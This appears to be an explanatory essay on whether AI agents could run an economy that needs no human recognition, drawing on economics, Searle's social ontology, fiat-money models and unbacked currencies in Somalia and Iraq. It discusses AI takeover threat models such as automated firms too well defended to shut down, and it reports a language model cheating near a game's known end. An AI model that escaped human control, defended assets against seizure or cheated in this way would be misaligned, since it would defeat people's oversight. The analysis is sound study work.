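# Could AI agents run an economy that needs no human recognition?

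## What would it mean for an AI economy to need no human recognition?

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and acts over many steps, including buying, selling and contracting, with little human direction. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey chapter for economists, borrows the example of an agent that could be told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The agent would have to pay suppliers, make deals and keep its earnings somewhere. Banks do not open accounts for programs, but the agent could use a digital wallet, which requires no identity document.

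A wallet is essentially a pair of long numbers called keys. The private key signs payments, and the public key lets everyone else check the signature. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) points out that anything that can generate such a pair can start trading at once. The keys control an entry in a ledger, a record of who holds what that the participants accept as authoritative. A bank keeps its own ledger, while a blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly. Each computer has a copy, checks that a new payment carries the right signature and that the payer has the funds, and adds it to the record in a batch. A mathematical fingerprint ties every batch to the one before, so nobody can change an old entry without being detected.

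Some blockchains also run smart contracts, programs that move assets automatically when stated conditions are met. In Xu's example, one agent hires another to do a computation and deposits the fee in a smart contract. The second agent submits a cryptographic proof that it did the work, and the contract checks the proof and releases the fee without a court or an escrow company. Xu also gives a commercial reason for agents to leave ordinary payment systems, which is that card processors charge a minimum of around $0.30 per payment, while an agent may want to pay $0.001 for a single answer from a model.

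In 2016, well before AI agents had wallets, Scott Alexander imagined a battery company that replaces its inventor, its workers and its chief executive with machines. In his essay *Ascended Economy?*, on the blog Slate Star Codex, an automated fund then buys the company, whose only customers are trucks carrying raw materials for other automated companies. If this happened everywhere, firms would borrow from, build for and sell to one another, with no person on either side of a transaction. Ten years later the question had become more practical. Jack Clark's *Into the mist* (2026), an issue of the newsletter Import AI, discusses Moltbook, a website where AI agents post to each other, and asks what happens once such agents have a currency to trade in.

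### Why it matters

At present people have a check on any AI system that grows rich, because they can stop honouring its claims to money and property. *Governing Governance* (2017) summarises the philosopher John Searle as arguing that money buys things because people accept it. Much the same is true of deeds and contracts. Human recognition here means that people and their institutions treat a claim as valid and act accordingly. An AI system has a fortune in the bank only while the bank, the courts and the people it pays continue to honour its claims.

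Andrew Critch and David Krueger warn in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) that if companies can keep an economy going without humans, humanity loses the leverage it has as a trading partner. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes what might follow. As humans' share of spending shrinks, markets could stop producing the resource-intensive goods people need, and the supply chains that keep them alive could be neglected.

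The economist Anton Korinek has a formal version. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, a set of conference slides, treats humans and machines symmetrically. Both use up output to maintain themselves and multiply, both supply labour, and both compete for land and energy in fixed supply. If machine productivity keeps growing, human wages and numbers fall towards zero in this model unless at least one of three conditions holds:

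- machines have no property rights of their own;
- nothing scarce that humans need is of any value to machines;
- human labour remains essential to something machines cannot do without.

The drift to zero is hard to take literally because the model assumes that population follows income, which poorly describes people in rich countries today. The list of conditions is more useful. Withholding recognition would satisfy the property condition, and human technicians and miners satisfy the labour condition for now. Both conditions would fail if an AI economy could hold property regardless of the law and repair itself.

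### Three kinds of independence

Stories about AI economies tend to run together three things that can come apart.

An economy has *institutional independence* if its money, enforcement and reputation work without human recognition. It has *material independence* if it produces and maintains its own energy, chips, buildings and machines without human labour. Ajeya Cotra's similar concept, "self-sufficient AI", refers to AI systems with enough physical infrastructure to survive and multiply if every human died. *Secure possession* means keeping control of physical assets, whether or not any law protects them.

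Agents on rented servers could have institutional independence but no other kind. They could pay each other in their own token and settle deals through smart contracts, but all of this would stop if the cloud company shut off the servers. Xu's proposal is similar. It is meant to decouple agents from human infrastructure, but the bottom layer of its five-layer design is hardware and energy, which agents buy from providers with the cryptocurrency they earn. Agents can then pay for their own computing, but this doesn't give them the means to make chips. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) argues more generally that robots and the energy demands of computing make an agent economy physical as well as digital.

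Suppose an ordinary listed company owns a robot-run chain of mines, chip plants and solar farms that repairs and replaces itself. The company is paid in dollars and sues late payers in court. The chain uses no human labour, but every claim the company has depends on human law.

*Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018) gives the computer virus as an example of holding resources by possession alone. A virus takes resources outside the property system by occupying other people's machines until somebody removes it, and it needs neither money nor factories to do so. Conversely, an economy with its own currency and factories could quickly lose everything to police with a warrant.

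The best-known story in which all three occur together is Critch's "production web", from *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Automated firms in materials, construction, utilities and precision manufacturing eventually trade so much with each other that they need no outside input. They switch to purely digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow. By the time people object, the firms' facilities are too widespread and well defended to shut down.

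Critch also tells a variant in which the banks automate and keep up, regulators keep demanding reports, and the firms never leave the banking system. People still cannot shut the firms down, because that would mean civil war against the firms and everyone who depends on them. These stories prove nothing, but the variant suggests that the new money, which agents already have, may be the least important part.

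### A sealed economy would be useless, but to whom?

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), by a group mostly at Google DeepMind, is the fullest attempt to classify agent economies. It sorts them by origin and by *permeability*. An agent economy is *intentional* if somebody builds it on purpose, say for a safe experiment, and *emergent* if it arises as a by-product of many people adopting agents. Permeability is how far events in the agent economy and the human economy can affect each other. Money, goods and problems can cross a permeable boundary in both directions, but not an impermeable one.

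Unless something changes, they expect an emergent and highly permeable economy, which in practice means agents taking part in the human one. They worry about contagion and cite the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse blamed mostly on automated trading. A separate currency for agents might help by putting a partial barrier between fast machine trading and everything else. But an economy's permeability results from what everybody does, so no single actor can set it, and raising a barrier takes collective action.

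They also think the barrier should never be complete, because "a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless" ("sandbox" is their term for an agent economy). Agents have to deal with people and businesses that use ordinary money. Three months later, in *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) described the same problem as a trade-off, in which the agent market gets its economic value from being able to affect the real world, but every channel it uses to do so can also cause harm. They settle for a boundary with monitored gates, and would tie each agent's cryptographic identity to a verified legal owner.

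Impermeability and independence are different properties. An agent economy that researchers seal inside a laboratory is impermeable but depends on them for all its electricity. An AI economy that sells software to half the world is highly permeable, but it might still be independent if it could continue after its customers left. Similarly, how much a country trades is a poor guide to whether it would survive an embargo.

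Tomašev and colleagues want to design agent markets that serve people, and by that standard they are right that a sealed economy would be useless. Alexander also called his closed economy "utterly pointless", though he granted that it could build mines, railways and perhaps spaceships. His smallest version has two firms. One turns steel into mining robots, and the other uses the robots to dig up more steel. Each takes the other's product as payment. They could go on expanding whether or not anybody wanted steel or robots.

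Korinek rejects outright, as a fallacy, the idea that an economy needs humans to provide demand. The algebra is short. Suppose there are L machines, each with productivity A, and each uses up s units of output per period to maintain and replace itself. With land and energy fixed, and no humans at all, total output is (AL)^(1−α), where α measures how much output depends on the fixed resources. The economy holds steady when upkeep absorbs exactly what the machines produce:

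sL = (AL)^(1−α), which gives L = (A^(1−α)/s)^(1/α).

That is a positive number of machines, which buy all of the output to maintain themselves. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) makes the same point in words, arguing that without humans, demand reduces to firms' demand for investment. In the simulations of *AI Agent Economics* (2026), agents that needed energy to keep running began to produce, exchange and negotiate without any economic instructions, so trade was evidently of some use to them. Korinek's algebra rests on the large assumption that machine labour can replace human labour in everything, so it takes material independence for granted. It shows that a machine-only economy is coherent, but doesn't show whether anyone or anything could build one.

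Alexander raised a better objection than pointlessness, which is that nobody has a reason to finance a closed loop of companies that sell only to each other. The first companies had to sell to people, the next could sell to companies that sell to people, and so on. A closed loop could therefore form only by accident. Two pieces of economic theory describe ways this could happen.

In a model by Ely and Szentes, which Hadfield and Koh describe in the September 2025 version of their chapter, machines can make either goods for humans or copies of themselves. Some "mutant" machines copy themselves faster than one for one, and buyers cannot perfectly distinguish them from normal machines. In every stable equilibrium, the mutants take over, all activity consists of AI producing AI, and human consumption falls to zero, even though nobody asks for this outcome.

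The other route requires only that traders spend their money sensibly, without any mutants. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models traders who share a fixed total amount of money, decide what portion of their own to spend with whom, and care about their long-run satisfaction. In an example with two powerful AIs and two humans, it assumes that any buyer gets more from a coin spent with either AI than from a coin spent with either human. In every equilibrium, the AIs then buy only from AIs and the humans only from humans, because the AIs have no reason to buy from people and so money a person spends with an AI never comes back to that person.

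*Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (2026) gives an example in which a person can get 100 units of satisfaction by spending a coin with an AI, or 5 by spending it with a neighbour. In equilibrium, the person chooses the neighbour, because the neighbour will later spend the coin with them. This takes patience, since 5 units every second round are worth more than a single 100 only to someone who values the next round at more than about 97.5 per cent of the present one.

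The superintelligence in the title of Cai and colleagues' paper is useless to the humans, but the two AIs in the model still serve each other well. The economy splits between humans and AIs without anyone planning it. This split depends a good deal on the model's assumption that the satisfaction a coin buys from each seller is fixed. Weaker producers ordinarily stay in business by lowering their prices until they are worth hiring, but the people in the model cannot do this.

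### Twelve firms and a power plant

An AI economy might consist of a dozen firms on one site, all run by AI agents. They have 10,000 AI chips and a solar and battery plant that supplies 20 megawatts continuously, or 2 kilowatts per chip, including power for the rest of each server, the network and the cooling. One firm runs the power plant and another runs the building. Several rent out computing time, and the others sell software, forecasts and designs to each other and to outside customers. The firms pay one another in their own token and keep their own ledger on their own machines. Because an agent has no legal personhood, a human-owned company holds title to the land, the panels and the chips. Title is the legal right to an asset, while control is the practical ability to use or move it.

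The twelve firms have institutional independence if they can go on trading when every bank, court and exchange refuses to recognise the token or their contracts. They have material independence if they are still running twenty years after technicians and suppliers stop coming, even if the banks remain friendly. They have secure possession if the company with the deeds sends a truck for the chips and, the next day, the chips are still there and the firms still control them. The description so far doesn't give the firms a way to make chips or to physically protect the ones they have.

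### The argument in steps

The full case for an AI economy that needs no human recognition runs like this:

1. Money, property and contracts work when the parties who trade accept them, and those parties need not be human.
2. Agents can use money that no state backs.
3. Agents can make each other keep agreements without courts.
4. Reputation can work among agents, even though anyone can copy or rename an agent.
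5. Left to trade with each other, agents keep a market working.
6. Agents can earn enough to pay their own costs, with no human sponsor.
7. Power plants and chips last long enough without human upkeep for machines to replace them.
8. AI-run machines can take over the whole supply chain, from the mine to the finished chip.
9. Agents can keep control of physical assets without legal title, and people cannot easily seize them.
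10. Defending those assets costs agents less than winning legal recognition would.
11. People cannot stop the economy by refusing to deal with it.
12. Therefore AI agents could sustain an economy that does not depend on people accepting its money, contracts and property.

The premise about cost differs from the others because agents could do without legal recognition even if that premise were false. But if recognition turned out to be cheaper than defence, they would have little reason to do without it, and their economy would probably seek it. Some of the other premises are harder to do without than others. If reputation fails, the twelve firms can demand deposits from each other, but if the supply chain fails, they can trade only until the spare parts run out.

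## Whose acceptance makes money and property exist?

The argument's first premise is that money, property and contracts work when the parties who trade accept them, and that those parties need not be human. Whether this is true depends on what acceptance involves, and John Searle's theory of acceptance differs from the one held by economists and philosophers who use game theory.

Searle (2006), in *Social Ontology*, begins with a puzzle about a twenty-dollar bill. Anyone who denies that the bill is worth twenty dollars is mistaken, yet nothing in its paper and ink gives it that value. The bill is money only because people collectively accept it as money, which makes this an *institutional fact*. A *brute fact*, such as the bill being made of paper, would hold whatever people thought.

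Searle's account of institutional facts has three parts. The first is that people can share attitudes. *Intentionality* is the philosophical term for the way mental states such as beliefs and desires are about something, and Searle uses *collective intentionality* for states of the form "we intend" or "we believe". A violinist, for instance, plays her part as a contribution to the orchestra's performance of the symphony. The second is that people can together give an object a function, as when a group uses a log as a bench. The log can serve as a bench because of its shape.

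Searle thinks the last ingredient separates humans from other animals, and he explains it with a parable. A community builds a wall around its dwellings. The wall decays into a line of stones that anyone could step over, but people still treat the line as a boundary. The stones now keep people in or out only because everyone accepts that they have a certain status. Searle calls this a *status function*, and the rule behind it has the form "X counts as Y in context C". Such rules can be stacked. Certain noises count as an English sentence, the sentence counts as a promise, and the promise counts as a contract. In an agent economy, a string of digits might count as a signature, the signature as a payment, and the payment as the end of a debt.

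Status functions carry rights and duties, which Searle calls *deontic powers*. If a field belongs to a farmer, the neighbours have a reason to keep their cattle off it even when they want the grass. Searle thinks deontic powers require language, or at least symbols. One of his reasons is that nothing in the field itself shows who owns it, just as his dog can see a man carry a ball across a line but cannot see that this is a touchdown. The other is that a promise still binds while everybody is asleep.

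At first Searle assumed that some physical object had to have the status. The philosopher Barry Smith pointed out to him that a corporation is not a physical object, and Searle came to think the same of money. On this view, money needs only a system of recorded numbers, in which a purchase lowers the buyer's number and raises the seller's, much as blindfold chess needs no pieces. This description, which predates the design of Bitcoin by two years, also fits a blockchain ledger fairly well.

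### Rules that nobody gains by breaking

Written rules are a poor guide to what people do. The speed limit on Massachusetts highways is 65 miles an hour, but Greif and Kingston (2011), in *Institutions*, point out that police sometimes stop cars doing 85 and never stop cars doing 68. Drivers respond to what they expect the police and other drivers to do, and the posted limit matters only so far as it shapes those expectations.

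Hindriks and Guala (2014), in *Institutions, Rules, and Equilibria*, define an institution as a rule in equilibrium. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each party, such that nobody can do better by changing their own while the others keep to theirs. Their main example is a game between two people who could use the same piece of land. In each cell, the first number is Ann's payoff and the second is Bob's:

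| | Bob uses the land | Bob stays off |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann uses the land** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **Ann stays off** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both use the land, they fight and get nothing. If both stay off, they waste it. If both follow the rule that the first to arrive uses the land and the other stays off, the latecomer gets 1 and would get 0 by using the land too. The first to arrive gets 2 and would get 1 by leaving. Neither gains by breaking the rule, and if each is first half the time, they average 1.5. Two of the twelve firms that want the same rack of chips tonight are in the same position, and their ledger can record which asked first.

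Some butterflies play this game too. When a male speckled wood flies into a patch of sunlight that another male already occupies, the two skirmish briefly and the intruder nearly always leaves. Hindriks and Guala don't count this as an institution, because the butterflies cannot adopt any other rule, whereas people can represent a rule in symbols, discuss it and switch to a different one. They therefore require three things of an institution: a coordination problem, strategies that depend on a shared signal (here, who came first), and a symbolic representation of the rule.

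On this theory, the word "property" is a convenient abbreviation. The rule "whoever occupies land first may use it" can be split into "land belongs to whoever occupies it first" and "whoever the land belongs to may use it". Together these have the form of Searle's "X counts as Y", but they require no more behaviour than the original rule did.

Searle (2015), in *Status functions and institutional facts*, rejected this completely. He argued that "Use the land if you came first" is an instruction that contains no *right* to use anything, and that Hindriks and Guala added the right themselves when they summarised the strategies. He also said that, leaving the law aside, his only reason to drive on the right is that everyone else does, whereas a promise obliges him to keep it even if most people break theirs. The economist Binmore (2015), in *Institutions, rules and equilibria*, argued instead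 that the equilibrium theory is the fundamental one.

Searle has a good point about what it means to make a promise, but it applies less clearly to what keeps property going, since he also writes that without other people's recognition, "your power is not worth a damn". If the twelve firms always leave each other's chips alone, they have something that works like property, whether or not any of them has a sense of duty.

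The dispute matters more when a trader could gain by cheating. A trader who feels bound by a promise may keep it anyway, while one who responds only to incentives will keep it if breaking it brings a loss later, such as a forfeited deposit or the end of a profitable relationship. According to Greif and Kingston, others can impose such a loss only if they know who cheated, want to punish the cheat and are physically able to do so, and the cheat cannot escape.

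### Can a machine accept anything?

Searle would almost certainly have denied that today's AI agents can accept money in his sense. In his account, a bill is money only because of people's attitudes toward it, but those attitudes don't themselves depend on what an observer thinks. A shopper who thinks "this is a twenty-dollar bill" thinks so whether or not anyone else believes she does. If an agent's "acceptance" of a token were only a human's way of describing its output, the agent would have no attitude of its own that could make the token money.

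Searle had argued since 1980 that a computer is in this situation. *Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980) describes a person who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room with an English rulebook for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. The person's answers could pass for a native speaker's, but the person understands none of them. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for intentionality, which in humans is a product of the brain. According to *John R. Searle, “What Your Computer Can’t Know” (2014)*, a summary on the teaching site COVE, he likewise argued in a 2014 article that when a computer adds 2 and 2, its output has no significance until a person interprets it. *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"* (Hibbard, 2014) quotes him as concluding that superintelligent computers would have "no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency".

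If Searle is right, the twelve firms' token would stop being money the moment every human vanished, even if the firms went on trading. Numbers would still change on their machines, but the changes would no longer count as payments.

Searle did not restrict institutions to humans in principle. *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (Searle 1990) allows that a thinking machine might be possible in some other material, such as silicon. In *Social Ontology* he adds that if some primates turn out to have rights and duties, "so much the better for them". He objects to the idea that a program alone could supply the attitudes institutions need, and this objection would not apply if AI agents had real intentionality from some other source.

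The equilibrium theory has weaker requirements. Hindriks and Guala define collective acceptance as whatever mental states an institution needs, and suggest that preferences, expectations and common knowledge may be enough. These are still mental terms, so a follower of Searle could object to them as well. But the payoffs in the land game are the same for anything that reliably stays off land when another has arrived first. The butterflies do this without any beliefs about property. Unlike the butterflies, a language model can represent a rule in symbols and exchange it for another.

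Money may not need collective acceptance even among humans. In *Searle and Menger on Money*, Tieffenbach (2010) looks for a counterexample to Searle in the economist Carl Menger's account of the origin of money. In that account, each trader accepts as payment whatever goods are easiest to pass on, and one good gradually becomes money without any agreement that it should.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about how to use the word "money". Searle says that a heart pumps blood whatever anyone thinks, and that an observer is involved only when somebody calls pumping its *function*. Similarly, if an agent sends a token and receives an hour of computing in return, the computing gets done whether or not anyone calls the token money. Withholding the word would do little to reassure people who are worried about an economy they cannot switch off.

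### How stable is the behaviour of AI agents?

The reply to Searle needs stable behaviour, and there is some evidence on this. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) describes an experiment in which 24 copies of a language model played a naming game. In each round the experimenters paired agents at random, and each agent picked one of ten letters. A pair gained points if their letters matched and lost points otherwise. The agents remembered only their last five encounters, and nobody told them that they belonged to a group. With three of the four models tested, the whole population settled on one letter by about the fifteenth round, and the fourth model took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

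So agents can arrive at a shared rule without a central authority. But the naming game is weak evidence about property. When agents agree on a letter, as when drivers agree on a side of the road, every player gains by matching and nobody has to give anything up. In the land game, one player has to settle for 1 while the other gets 2. The models used in the naming game are also far behind today's.

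*From the Physics of Society to a Sociology of Artificial Agents* (Bülbül, 2026) proposes the term "artificial social fact" for a pattern that arises from repeated interaction among agents and then shapes what other agents do. Bülbül warns that an agent may write "I trust you" without meaning what a person would mean by it. The pattern can still be measured. *The Hermon Moment* (Grinbaum, 2026) describes a 2026 case in which AI agents produced conventions, ownership rules and commitments among themselves that came to constrain them. Some of the agents cited these as reasons for acting. This is closer to Searle's deontic powers than anything in the naming game, although the reasons an agent gives may not be what caused its behaviour.

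*Time Without Death* (Liu, 2026) presents the most direct challenge, arguing that much of human obligation and trust is a way of coping with the fact that people die. Machines can learn how mortal beings behave, but in Liu's view mortality does not bind them, because an operator can copy them or restore them to an earlier state. In one experiment, simple learning programs played a game in which one party has to invest before the other can honour or break a commitment. When commitments were irreversible, parties invested about 95 per cent of the time and their partners honoured almost every commitment. When a party could roll its commitment back, investment fell to about 5 per cent, and Liu concludes that "reversible agents cannot promise".

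This result fits the equilibrium theory well. Whatever inner life the programs had or lacked was the same in both versions of the game, and they kept their commitments once they could no longer take them back. A ledger can make commitments irreversible from outside the programs. For example, an agent restored to yesterday's state does not get back the deposit it paid this morning into a smart contract on other people's computers.

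Another of Liu's findings fits less well with the reply to Searle. A frontier language model played a repeated game in which cheating is advantageous in the last rounds, and it cheated heavily near the end. When Liu removed the game's name and gave the moves neutral labels, the model did not cheat at all. It had apparently recognised the game and played it as textbooks describe. There were only three runs, but Ashery and colleagues also found that their agents treated two equivalent letters differently. An equilibrium among such agents could therefore depend on wording, and they might follow a rule called a "lease" but not the same rule under another name.

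Acceptance also takes separate parties. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, list four conditions for a real society of agents:

- each agent has objectives that it can pursue against the others;
- the agents share rules;
- they make their own decisions;
- there are many of them, and they interact over time.

They think that no existing system meets all four conditions. A planner, a programmer and a reviewer that exist only to produce one piece of software fail the first. If one company ran all twelve firms as parts of a single plan, their token would be a bookkeeping device, and the question of who accepts it would hardly arise.

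### Which group has to accept?

Searle's formula includes a context, which can be small. Hindriks and Guala mention medieval Finland, where squirrel pelts were money. The pelts were money there whether or not anyone in Cairo would have accepted them. Similarly, the agents' token needs acceptance only from those who trade in it. So on either theory, the first premise seems to hold for money, provided agents can accept things at all.

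Outsiders can interfere with a group's money or property even when everyone in the group accepts it. Players of the online game World of Warcraft buy equipment from each other with gold that exists only on the publisher's servers. The gold works as money among players, but the publisher can delete an account and everything in it without persuading any player that the gold is worthless. Agents that trade on somebody else's servers are in much the same position.

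Prisoners have a little more independence in choosing their money. After American federal prisons banned smoking in 2004, many prisoners switched from paying each other in cigarettes to paying in pouches of mackerel, which few of them wanted to eat. Mackerel can circulate as money without the guards accepting it, but guards can confiscate a hoard, and the prison shop controls how many pouches come in.

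Whether an unrecognised state can keep its money and institutions depends heavily on which outsiders it faces. Somaliland declared its independence from Somalia in 1991, and for more than thirty years it ran its own currency, courts and police while almost no other government recognised it. Biafra, which broke away from Nigeria in 1967, also had a government and a currency, but the Nigerian army defeated it in January 1970 and its banknotes lost their value. Biafrans had accepted their money as Somalilanders accept theirs, but Nigeria was willing and able to conquer them.

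Outsiders can also act against an owner through assets held elsewhere. A British couple, the Orams, built a house in Northern Cyprus, a state that only Turkey recognises, on land whose Greek Cypriot owner had fled in 1974. Their local deed was accepted in the north, where the courts of the Republic of Cyprus have no power. The original owner sued them in the Republic and won, and in 2010 the Court of Appeal in London held that the judgment was enforceable in England, where the Orams had property. An AI economy with a well-defended site and a bank account abroad would have the same weakness.

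Some refusals by outsiders are less serious. Searle takes an example from the economist Hernando de Soto, who studied people in countries such as Egypt who hold land without deeds. Their neighbours accept that the land is theirs, and by Searle's account this gives them real rights against those neighbours. But banks will not lend against land without a deed, so the landholders can't use it to raise capital, though they can live on it and farm it.

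Searle also objects to Hindriks and Guala by citing the land that white settlers took from Native Americans, asking sarcastically whether this was supposed to be an equilibrium. The case is just as awkward for his own theory, because Native communities had their own accepted claims to land, and these did not protect them from settlers who did not recognize those claims.

An outsider can even interfere by joining in. Once the agents in the naming game had agreed on a letter, Ashery and colleagues added a few agents that always used a different one. If this minority was large enough, everyone else switched to its letter. The number required varied with the model and the letter. An equilibrium protects a rule against one agent changing its behaviour, but not necessarily against many changing together. Anybody who can add enough agents to an open market may therefore be able to change its conventions.

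*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) recommends keeping the institutions that agents use under legitimate human authority. That may well be wise advice for the institutions' designers, but neither theory requires human authority for the institutions to work.

### Why a power plant is different from a ledger entry

Suppose the twelve firms' ledger shows that one firm has 500 tokens and owns the solar panels. The two entries look alike, but they depend on acceptance to different degrees.

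Having 500 tokens just means that the other firms are ready to treat the record as correct and to supply goods when the number changes. An outsider who rejects the record does not alter it. To destroy the tokens, the outsider would have to stop the computers that keep the ledger, or nearly all of them if copies exist in many places.

The panels produce electricity because of their physical structure, just as the knife that Searle contrasts with a banknote cuts because of its own. The firms could not produce 20 megawatts by agreement alone. The ledger entry determines only which firm may use the panels, and only among those who accept the ledger. It is like the line of stones in Searle's parable, which works as a boundary only for those who recognize it. The other eleven firms will respect the entry, but the human-owned company that holds the deeds can ignore it and drive a truck up to the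 panels.

A small change to the land game makes this precise. The players are now the company and the firm that controls the panels. The payoffs are as before, except that the company gets 2 − *c* if it takes the panels and the firm resists, where *c* is the company's loss from the fight. In the original game *c* was 2, so the company would get nothing from a fight and do better by staying away. If *c* is less than 1, the company gets more than 1 by taking the panels even if the firm resists, and 2 if it does not, so it will take them whatever the firm does. The firm's best response is to give way, which gets it 1 instead of 0.

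The rule that the other eleven firms follow among themselves doesn't affect this calculation. A rule about a physical asset is in equilibrium only if following it is the best response for everyone who can reach the asset, including those who never agreed to it. The panels stay where they are only if the company accepts the firm's claim or faces a *c* above 1. Police who side with the company lower *c*. Armed guards would raise it, as would the company's dependence on something that only the firms can supply.

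## Can AI agents use money that no state backs?

The twelve firms' token is useless except as payment. A firm has a reason to sell an hour of computing for a token only if it expects another firm to accept the token later. Economists call such money *fiat money* if nobody promises to redeem it for anything else. The dollar is fiat money backed by a state, and the argument's second premise is that agents could use fiat money without that backing.

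Many economists have thought that fiat money depends on the state. Luther and White distinguish two versions of this view in *Positively Valued Fiat Money after the Sovereign Disappears*. In one, the state makes its money legal tender, so creditors must accept it for debts. In the other, the state accepts the money for taxes, and Abba Lerner wrote in 1947 that once it does, "the trick is done". People who owe tax will sell things to get the money, and people who owe none can accept it too, because they can pass it on to those who do.

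In Carl Menger's account, money arises without a state as traders gradually settle on whatever goods are easiest to pass on. This works well for silver or salt, which some people want for their own sake, but it is less clear how traders would start accepting a token that nobody wants for its own sake.

A third theory treats money as a substitute for a record. In *Money is memory*, published in a journal in 1998, Kocherlakota studies economies in which nobody can commit to future behaviour. In some, people have money, a useless object in fixed supply. In others, they have "memory", meaning that each person knows the full history of everyone they have dealt with, directly or indirectly. He proves that memory allows any pattern of exchange that money allows. On this view, a banknote in a baker's till is rough evidence that the baker once supplied somebody with bread.

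### How many others have to accept it?

Kiyotaki argues in *Acceptability, Means of Payment, and Media of Exchange* that people accept fiat money because others do, provided it isn't too costly to hold. He and Randall Wright modeled this in 1989, and Dentler (2026) works through a small version with French, Swedish and Greek traders in the lecture notes *Money Is Memory*. The traders in the model can also be AI agents.

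Suppose a large market has three kinds of agents in equal numbers. The first kind sells computing and wants forecasts, the second sells forecasts and wants designs, and the third sells designs and wants computing. No two agents want each other's products, so barter is impossible. In each round the agents meet in random pairs. A seller loses 0.2 units of satisfaction by producing something, and a buyer gains 1 by getting the right product. Half the agents start with a token. An agent can hold only one token at a time, so it has to spend it before it can sell again. Every agent values the next round at 0.7 of the present one.

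An agent with a token has a one in three chance of meeting the right kind of seller, and a one in two chance that this seller has no token yet. It can therefore spend the token with probability 1/6 in each round, if sellers accept tokens. Dentler assumes that they all do. If each seller accepts only with probability π, a token that an agent earns now and spends later is worth

0.7(π/6) ÷ (1 − 0.7(1 − π/6)).

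The agent should accept the token if this is more than the 0.2 it costs to earn one.

| Chance that a seller accepts | Value of a token | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.28 | accept |
| 80% | 0.24 | accept |
| 64% | 0.20 | either |
| 50% | 0.16 | refuse |
| 0% | 0 | refuse |

If agents expect the token's acceptance rate to be above about 64 per cent, each does best to accept it, and acceptance rises to 100 per cent. If they expect a lower rate, each does best to refuse it, and the token becomes worthless. Both outcomes are stable, because an agent loses by accepting a token that all the others refuse or by refusing one that all the others accept.

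The tipping point depends heavily on the agents' patience. Agents that trade many times an hour might value the next round at 0.99 of the present one, and the token would then need only about 1.5 per cent acceptance. If they value the next round at less than 0.6 of the present one, even universal acceptance is not enough. Fast trade therefore helps fiat money, as long as the trade has no known end. Dentler points out that nobody wants the token in a final round, so nobody should accept it in the round before, and so on back to the start. This could matter to firms whose lease runs out on a fixed date, especially if they reason like the language model in Liu's experiment, which cheated heavily near the end of a game of known length.

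Luther and White describe later versions of the model in which some traders are government agents who accept the money whatever the others do. If there are enough of them, everyone else accepts it too. The mathematics would be the same if these traders were not government agents. Eleven of the twelve firms owe the power firm for electricity. If the power firm announced that it would take the token as payment, those firms would have a reason to accept the token, just as taxpayers have a reason to accept the money they can pay their taxes in.

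### Somalia and Iraq

The Somali shilling lost its state backing in January 1991, when President Siad Barre fled Mogadishu. Looters destroyed the central bank, and no national government replaced his. The shilling kept circulating anyway. On 31 March 1992, a dollar was worth 3,800 shillings.

The regions of Somaliland and Puntland later set up their own governments, which might have supported the currency, so Luther and White exclude the years when this was possible. In the remaining periods, January to May 1991 and January 1995 to August 1998, no state made anyone accept shillings or collected taxes in them. Luther and White explain the shilling's survival by habit. A trader who saw everyone accept the notes yesterday expects the same today, and knows that other traders expect it too. They think a government was probably needed to launch the shilling in 1962 but was no longer needed by 1991.

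The shilling lost most of its value because anyone with a foreign printer could make more. The faction leader Mohamed Farah Aideed ordered about 165 billion shillings from a Canadian company in 1996, and unofficial notes eventually totaled an estimated 481 billion. According to the summary of a 2012 George Mason University thesis, the 1,000-shilling note fell from $0.30 in 1991 to $0.03 in 2008, then held steady because printing another note cost about that much. Forgers couldn't get around this limit by printing larger denominations, since most Somalis refused any introduced after 1991.

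In April 2026, traders in Mogadishu stopped accepting the 1,000-shilling note, the last one in wide use. Radio Ergo's *Small family savings evaporate overnight as Somali 1,000 shilling notes rejected* (2026) describes a displaced mother of seven who closed her shop on 17 April because nobody would take the five million shillings she had saved, worth about $175 at the rate the station gives for her earlier takings. People protested in the city of Baidoa the same day, and one of them complained in Dawan Africa's *Protests erupt in Baidoa over rejection of Somali shilling* (2026) that the money had been working two days before. The New Humanitarian's *Somalia* (2026) reports that the government declared refusal a crime, but many traders kept refusing the notes.

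The search model fits both events better than the state theories do. The shilling survived without a state, and thirty-five years later a state could not make traders accept it again. By then the notes were falling apart, and people with phones could pay in dollars instead. Radio Dalsan's *Last shilling standing* (2026) gives an estimate that nearly 98 per cent of the notes were counterfeit. A digital token doesn't wear out, but AI agents could probably switch to a rival currency even faster than Mogadishu's traders did.

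Iraq's "Swiss dinar", named after the Swiss plates used to print it, stayed in use for ten years after its issuer stopped backing it (King 2004, *The Institutions of Monetary Policy*). After the Gulf War of 1991, Saddam Hussein no longer controlled the Kurdish north of Iraq. In May 1993 his central bank withdrew the 25-dinar note and gave citizens three weeks to exchange it for a new one. People in the north held most of the old notes and could not exchange them, so they kept using them.

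Nobody had issued a Swiss dinar since 1989. Saddam's government, meanwhile, printed so many new "Saddam" dinars that the cash in circulation rose from 22 billion dinars at the end of 1991 to 584 billion four years later. When his regime fell in 2003, one Swiss dinar was worth about 300 Saddam dinars.

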